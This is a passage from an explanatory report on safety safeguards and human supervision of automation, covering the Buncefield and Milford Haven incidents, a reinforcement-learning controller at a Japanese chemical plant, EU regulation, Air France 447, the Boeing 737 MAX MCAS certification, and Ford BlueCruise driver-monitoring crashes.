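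The switch failed because its test lever was not locked in the working position. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering it disabled the switch. The lowered position was for testing switches used to detect low levels, and it had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but Motherwell's staff seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After each test, the lever stayed down or was free to drop, so the depot could have a record of successful tests for a switch that testing had left disabled. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever going below horizontal.

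The eight supervisors had come to rely on the alarms to control filling, and each used them differently. Sometimes they let the level go past the "high" alarm and, when storage was short, past the "high-high" alarm. The written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable. Because the supervisors used alarms meant to warn of a problem as routine signals to switch tanks, they had no warning in reserve on the night the gauge stuck.

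The supervisors were partly complacent in the sense used for the 1993 experiments, since a gauge that sticks every week deserves frequent checks, but they did not trust the gauge very much. One of them had asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable, and they kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. They relied on equipment they doubted because they had little else. For two of the depot's three pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912, they could not see the flow rate or even whether the line was running. They worked 12-hour shifts, and overtime sometimes brought their week to 84 hours. They tried to allow 15 minutes to brief the next shift, but this time was unpaid, and the handover form covered only the third pipeline.

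The managers had less excuse. By early April 2004 they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet they kept using the tank until a replacement switch arrived in July. The busy tank next to it had run without a working switch for at least nine months. This is hard to explain unless people assumed that the gauge and the supervisors would always stop the filling in time. The Competent Authority described the result as circular, because the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, and the inoperable switch made it depend more on the gauge. At the sentencing in 2010, the judge blamed the companies for slackness and "a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

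At Buncefield, as on the Royal Majesty, several apparent safeguards shared one source of error. Unlike the ship, Buncefield also had a separate sensor, which would very probably have prevented the explosion if someone had fitted a padlock costing a few pounds. A safeguard designed to be independent gives little protection unless somebody checks the condition in which the last test left it.

### Too many alarms: Milford Haven

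Buncefield's operators had no alarm when they needed one, but eleven years earlier, operators at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had far too many. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the plant, and a valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve, eventually escaped into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, injuring 26 people.

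HSE's investigators found that in the last 11 minutes two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and respond. The displays also lacked an overview of the process, so the operators could not easily compare the flow into a vessel with the flow out.

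In 1999 EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published guidance on alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives its benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The table compares these figures with figures from some real plants. The Longford figure comes from an incident at an Esso gas plant in Australia, where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

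| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark, steady operation | 1 at most, on average |
| EEMUA benchmark, just after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| A petrochemical plant, average | About 10 |
| Longford, during one incident | About 118 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |
| Buncefield, Tank 912's level alarms after the gauge stuck | 0 |

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, but the average rate fell by only 26%, to about seven times the benchmark, which suggests it had not dealt with the worst nine. HPOG also warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will abandon the alarm list in an emergency. At Milford Haven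 the rate was 25 a minute, so ignoring the list would have been a reasonable way to cope, even though operators would have missed any useful alarms on it.

An operator needs more than a low alarm rate. The stuck gauge at Buncefield set off no alarm, so it would easily have met EEMUA's benchmarks. Later versions of the depot's gauging software could raise an alarm when a level stayed still but should have been rising according to the filling data. This extra alarm would have been worthwhile because it makes a silent failure obvious, as Bainbridge recommended.

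### A plant can stop, but a vehicle may not be able to

A petrol tank with its inlet closed stays safe indefinitely. Many plants have a similar safe state, which changes the handover because an automatic trip can act before the operator works out what happened. If the operator takes an hour to do so, the plant loses an hour's production.

A car at 130 km/h cannot immediately reach a safe state. It has to steer and brake correctly until it stops, and it may then be stationary in a lane of fast traffic. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. In HSE's terms, these are continuous functions, where a failure creates danger directly, and engineers rate them by failures per hour. Unnecessary stops also matter more than they do in a plant, where the owner can set a trip cautiously and accept some false shutdowns. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily may cause a collision.

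Stopping a process plant does not always make it safe. Some chemical reactions keep heating themselves after the feed stops, and a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Stopping and restarting a large plant can also be hazardous. Even where a shutdown would be safe, staff may be reluctant to order one. Investigators found that staff at Milford Haven tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. At Buncefield, the supervisors believed that slowing two of the pipelines could bring a financial penalty. A trip protects against this pressure as well as against inattention, because it works without an operator having to decide that the loss of production is justified.

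Buncefield's supervisors could not easily have stopped the flow of petrol even if they had noticed the tank overfilling. Their screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring company's site.

### Learned control in working plants

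The equipment that failed at Buncefield was all conventional. Since 2022, some plants have also used controllers based on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours actions that score well. The best-documented one runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

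Conventional controllers could not handle two of the column's valves because rain and temperature changes kept disturbing the process. Operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, trained its algorithm on a simulator of the plant, so the software did not learn by making mistakes on the real column. Engineers then compared its decisions with past and live operating data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they sent the model back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months the software only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted.

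The software took direct control of the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran them for 35 days, replacing roughly 3,400 rounds of manual adjustment. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the operators only had to monitor it and that all the product met the required standard. The controller then went into routine use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. These results come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, so they probably show the project at its best.

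Rule-based limits restricted what the software could do, the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown remained active, and operators could switch the software off. At a Yokogawa users' conference that Control Global covered, an ENEOS manager said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". Operators could see what the valves were doing but did not always understand why. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Asking permission is a worrying habit in operators who may need to act quickly, but it was less dangerous here because the automatic trips still worked.

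Staff are no longer nervous about the controller and now describe its reliability as "100%". It has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. That is a good record, but a controller that failed on average once every 16 months would still have about a 5% chance of running four years without a failure. The record may also cover more than one version of the controller. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presented the same model's continued use after a maintenance shutdown as a strength, but in a later account it describes a new version starting after the spring 2022 shutdown.

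If the AI misbehaves, staff say they can return to normal operation, which presumably means adjusting these valves by hand again, because the normal system could not manage them by itself. ENEOS said it wanted the AI partly because experienced operators were retiring. In a few years, the people on shift may never have run the column manually, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The trips make this tolerable, because a crew that cannot hold the level can shut the column down.

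Larger installations have followed. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and needed far fewer manual interventions. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* describes a plan by Evonik and Siemens in Germany to start new functions in an advisory mode and later let them act within set safety limits. TotalEnergies has instead piloted an assistant for operators at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in a project that involved large language models (Control Global, *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker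 unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, 2026). Such an assistant leaves the decision with a person, so the main danger is automation bias.

Keeping a conventional trip around a learned controller is sound engineering, because nobody has to prove how the controller will behave in every situation, only that the trip will work when a level or pressure passes its limit. The weakness, as at Buncefield, is that people may rely on a trip that does not work. One of the Yokkaichi staff, asked whether he had worried about AI running a plant, said he had not and mentioned the safety instrumentation. If the controller performs so well that the trip never operates, managers may see little reason to spend money on maintaining it.

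### European rules and safety standards

European law concentrates on automatic trips. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lets manufacturers assess most products themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025) lists six categories that need an outside assessor. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), manufacturers of self-evolving machines must also ensure that the machine logs its safety-related decisions and that people can still intervene.

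The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the much more common ones that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessor by freezing the model. Freezing helps because the version in use is the one that was tested, but it doesn't address situations the tests left out, which is the harder problem with learned systems. The broad reading would therefore make more sense for safety.

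Until a second law changed the arrangements in July 2026, AI that performed a safety function in a machine was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements of the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime, and IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that self-evolving safety components still need the outside assessment. But the Regulation could apply for 18 months without its detailed rules on AI. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* criticises the change because AI is taking over tasks that mechanical guards or human judgement used to perform. Whether protection has become weaker will depend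 on the requirements the Commission writes.

The new EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also clarifies what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system meant only for automation or better performance does not qualify. By that test, a machine-learning replacement for Buncefield's high-level switch would qualify, but a controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not. This distinction is reasonable as long as the trip is independent of the controller, but it does not account for how a poor controller can make the plant need its trip much more often.

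Engineers have less guidance than lawyers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, has the same scope and is still in preparation. The comment period on a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. Meanwhile, engineers at a plant like Yokkaichi can assess their conventional trips with methods the industry has used for decades, but those methods help much less when the trip itself is a trained network.

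## What certification assumes of pilots: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike most process plants, an airliner cannot stop while its operators diagnose a fault, so when its automation disconnects, the pilots must find the cause while flying the aircraft. To certify an aircraft, manufacturers rate how dangerous each failure would be, and many of the ratings assume that the crew will recognise the problem and respond correctly. In the crashes of an Airbus A330 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019, which killed 574 people, the crews did not respond as the ratings assumed.

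### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. After it crashed, its flight recorders lay on the seabed for 23 months. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, uses the recorders' data to reconstruct the flight.

The A330 measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. While the aircraft was cruising through cloud at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked all three probes. The measured speeds fell sharply and disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal law, but not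 in this form of alternate law.

An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On Air France 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, which left one copilot flying and the other monitoring.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up, and a stall warning soon sounds briefly, twice |
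| 02:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot sets full thrust and keeps the nose up |
| Soon after 02:11 | All three speed displays agree again. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet and begins to fall |
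| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the speed displays were wrong only at the start, and none for much more than a minute. The BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds with no input from the flying pilot and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height. He needed only to make gentle corrections to keep the wings level.

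### Why the crew lost control

The BEA attributed the first sharp pull on the stick to the startle effect. Any crew would have been surprised, and this pilot had already been worrying about turbulence ahead. Startle is a weaker explanation for why he kept pulling. The BEA suggested several possible reasons but could not choose between them. One was that he was half-consciously making the climb he had wanted to make earlier.

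In 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of Air France 447 reacted similarly at first but responded very differently to the stall warning.

Lack of practice probably contributed to that difference. Neither Air France copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Pilots practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. The flying pilot may have been recalling the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off, which included full thrust with the nose about 12.5 degrees up. At 38,000 feet the engines have too little power in reserve for that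 to work.

The warnings were also confusing. The system ignored angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, on the assumption that they were no longer valid. In the deep stall, this silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, kept reappearing and at times indicated a climb. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed but displayed no message saying so. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

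The crew also coordinated poorly. The captain left the cockpit without formally naming the less experienced copilot as his stand-in. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, but did not give a target. The flying pilot never said what he was trying to do. Later the monitoring pilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

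One accident cannot show how much each of these problems mattered, but other flights provide some evidence. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Nine of the crews had stall warnings, and many crews in a wider set of reports said they had found such warnings implausible. None of the 13 crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. So it was ordinary for crews not to use the procedure, or to doubt a brief stall warning. Air France 447 differed from these flights in its long nose-up input, which nobody corrected.

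The people responsible for safety also took false reassurance from the earlier flights. Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew that the probes could ice up, but regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Nobody noticed that crews were not using the procedure. Thirteen good outcomes were also weak evidence that the risk was low, because even if one crew in 20 lost control in these conditions, there would be about an even chance of 13 successes in a row. Air France had begun to replace the probes, and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident.

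### Two safeguards that failed together

Certification ranks failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the loss of all airspeed readings was ranked as major. This rating was based on the assumption that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that the accident had not supported these assumptions, and that steadying the aircraft and diagnosing the problem can fail together. A crew still struggling to steady the aircraft has no attention left for diagnosis.

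Suppose that one crew in 100 fails to steady the aircraft and one in 100 fails to diagnose the fault, and that either step alone would prevent a crash. If the failures were independent, one crew in 10,000 would fail at both. If the same crews failed at both, one in 100 would. The tank gauge and its alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness because they shared a sensor, but an engineer can trace a shared sensor on a wiring diagram. It is much harder to find out in advance that two human responses both depend on the crew staying calm for the same few seconds.

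French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible". According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, it found that they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026), and Airbus (2026) stressed that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

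The BEA's findings support the court's view that the companies had warning of the problem. They do not establish whether the companies were solely responsible, because the BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. Its list of causes includes the pilots' inputs and the training and design that made those inputs more likely.

### Experiments on fading skill and surprise

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested what pilots lose when automation does most of the flying by having sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out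 the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

A larger experiment found that hand-flying skill declines as well. In the study, which Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported in 2016, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Both results can be right, since a pilot may fly less precisely than before and still fly safely.

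Air France 447's flying pilot had logged 61 hours in the previous 30 days, with only two take-offs and one landing, a pattern that would worry Haslbeck and Hoermann. But neither their experiment nor Casner's tested hand-flying near the top of an aircraft's altitude range, which most pilots had never practised. Recognising that the instruments had failed was probably a more important skill for the Air France crew, and it was among the skills Casner's pilots found hard.

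Surprise makes even a practised response less reliable. In 2013 Casner and other colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off, either in the familiar form used in training or unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones varied much more and were often less appropriate. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and colleagues asked 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall in a moving simulator. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery steps they had just practised when the stall came as a surprise.

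A certification test in which pilots know what is coming therefore overestimates how well they will do in service. Even the surprise trials probably overestimate this, because nobody in a simulator is in danger. Training can help to some extent. In another experiment, published in 2018, Landman's group trained ten pilots on varied and unpredictable scenarios and ten on predictable ones, and the first group handled a later surprise better. US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls since 2019, which fills one gap the BEA identified, but the exercise still won't surprise pilots who expect it.

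### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines in redesigned housings, which tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked.

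MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In the accidents it then moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. They could disable MCAS with two cutout switches, but these also disconnected their electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by hand.

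Three crews are known to have met a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS.

| Flight | Difference between sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous Lion Air flight of the aircraft that crashed, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed, killing 189 |
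| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Partly countered the first movement and used the cutout switches, but later appears to have switched the electric trim back on | Crashed, killing 157 |

The Ethiopian flight is the hardest to attribute to ignorance of the procedure. Four months earlier the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew discussed and used the switches, but by then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, they made two brief electric trim inputs, which were possible only with the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

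### How the rating depended on the pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. In usual practice, a major failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Designers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, it could not have let a single sensor trigger MCAS.

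The rating rested on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the forces on the column, and follow the procedure they had memorised if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB report does not define "immediate" in seconds.

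The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020 after an 18-month inquiry, says federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Drivers in the Gothenburg test-track experiment took roughly four seconds to switch off their automation after a clear request to do so.

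One slow response does not show how long a typical pilot would take. But if a test pilot who knows the aircraft needs more than ten seconds, the manufacturer has good reason to test more people, especially ordinary airline pilots. The committee also criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and for withholding information from the FAA.

Boeing tested the hazard rating with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column forces and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the cause, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the accident flights, some of these warnings began at take-off, well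 before MCAS moved the stabiliser.

The test showed how pilots responded to one clear symptom, but Boeing applied the result to a failure with many. A shaking column is a sign that the nose may be too high, so a nose-down movement may at first seem less obviously wrong. The airspeed and altitude alerts each had their own checklist, and the crew had no guidance on which to do first. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists. MCAS also paused after each movement, so it did not look much like the continuous stabiliser runaway for which pilots had a memorised procedure.

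A hypothetical example shows how much the assumption about pilots can matter. Suppose that the sensor fails in this way once in a million flights. If one crew in 1,000 mishandles the failure, there will be one crash in every billion flights. If one crew in three mishandles it, there will be one in every three million. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would make three million flights in less than two years. Better sensors would reduce failures but would not correct the assumption.

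The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It attributed this partly to FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts. A joint FAA and industry study had pointed out in 2002 that there was no good method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a given design. When the NTSB issued its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that they did not include an analysis of the accident pilots' actions.

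The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function and that separate groups of FAA staff had received information about it in fragments. This made it hard for anyone at the agency to see what the software could do. A reviewer could therefore accept the assumption about pilots without knowing that one sensor could trigger both MCAS and a set of misleading alerts.

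### What changed after the accidents

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Its review, FAA (2022), lists safety issues including the single sensor, the repeated commands, the strength of the stabiliser movement, and the crew's recognition and response. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. The engineering changes are more important than the training because they limit the harm when a crew responds slowly or wrongly.

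In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the FAA's (2021) summary of section 119(b), the agency may not approve a new or amended aircraft design unless the applicant has accounted for realistic assumptions about how pilots respond. Applicants must support these assumptions with test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. A manufacturer can therefore no longer justify assuming a four-second response just by citing guidance that allows it.

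The Act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features. The FAA's *N 8110.120* counts among these any software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, a description that fits MCAS well. It also covers safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Including handling software explicitly is useful because a rule based only on severity could miss a system that its manufacturer had wrongly rated as only major.

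Another provision, similar to an earlier NTSB recommendation, required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that ranks warnings and helps pilots decide what to do first. In December 2022 Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning. Air France 447 suggests that ranking alerts is useful but not enough, because the A330 already had a screen that ranked its messages and none of them identified the cause.

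In August 2024 the FAA amended its rules for safety assessments of aircraft systems, including flight controls, to make the requirements more comprehensive and consistent (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). FlightGlobal reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants hazard assessments to predict accurately whether pilots will recognise, interpret and respond to a failure, and to account for any new hazards their mistakes could create.

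As of 2026, US law requires realistic assumptions about pilots, but the methods for meeting that requirement are less developed. GAMA (2023), a review by an association of aircraft manufacturers, listed crew assumptions, response times and the choice of representative pilots among twelve topics that needed work. The association published guidance on choosing pilots for tests only in December 2025 (*Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*).

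Even if 20 well-chosen crews all handle a failure correctly in a simulator, the result cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that one crew in eight would fail. Tests this small can expose a bad assumption, as Boeing's 2012 session should have done, but they cannot show that crews are reliable enough to contain a catastrophic failure. The manufacturer therefore has to make the failure rarer or its consequences milder.

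### Failures that pilots prevent from becoming accidents

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of pilots, because when a crew handles a failure well there is usually no accident to investigate. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to correct this in 2019. They took an earlier finding that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and applied it to roughly 244 million airline departures over ten years. This gave nearly 49 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction. There were 388 accidents in the same period, and the researchers assumed that human error contributed to 80% of them. On these figures, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident to which human error contributed.

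The ratio is a useful reminder of what accident statistics leave out, but it overstates how often pilots save an aircraft. Many malfunctions are minor, and the flight would have ended safely with little or no action from the crew. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many of those 49 million flights would have crashed without the crew's intervention.

Individual cases are more convincing. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean twice pitched sharply downwards because its flight computers had acted on false angle-of-attack data. The automation had failed in broadly the same way as on the MAX. More than 100 people were hurt, but the pilots regained control each time and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. Other crews who coped with failures include the 13 Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings and the Lion Air crew who landed safely.

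These cases are a strong argument against removing pilots as the weak part of the system, but they do not justify assuming that the next crew will succeed. A successful rescue can also hide the danger. The Lion Air crew who landed safely told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts, but did not log that the column had shaken throughout the flight or that they had used the cutout switches. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the faulty sensor. The first crew also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew of Lion Air 610 had no such help, and it would be rarer still with the smaller crews that EASA has studied.

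## Watching the driver: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Airlines train their pilots to supervise an autopilot and test them regularly, while the owner of a Level 2 car gets a manual. Carmakers increasingly fit a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to assess whether the driver is paying attention to the road and warns him if he is not. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with such a system ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing three people. In both cars, the system had classed the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before the crash. This account draws on the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

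### What BlueCruise leaves to the driver

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system. It keeps the car in its lane, holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic. On most roads with clear lane markings, drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel. On certain mapped motorways they can let go at speeds up to 80 mph, but they must still watch the road.

Stopped cars are a particular danger. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle the sensors had never detected moving. A bridge or a road sign can register as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for one would endanger the traffic behind. The Mach-E also had automatic emergency braking, but this worked only when the camera and radar together gave the highest level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that level for a stationary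 car at night and high speed.

At 75 mph in the dark, the driver was therefore practically the only protection against a car stopped in his lane. The manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver whose car has slowed behind thousands of moving vehicles could easily assume that it will also slow for a stopped one. His trust would lack specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

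### How the monitor turns gaze into a warning

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software assigns his gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central touchscreen or a side window. The system counts him as attentive only when he is looking at the windscreen. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, he gets a message and a chime. If he is looking at the instrument display, he gets only the message at first, and the chime follows three seconds later. If he still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning he can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

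The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever receiving a warning. This driver would spend 96% of the trip looking elsewhere and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres during each look away.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and neither its driver nor the car braked or steered away.

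The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, so the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Some of its rear lights were probably on, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

The monitor warned the driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was about 270 metres away, and he had nearly four seconds to start braking firmly and still stop in time. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds before the crash.

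| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
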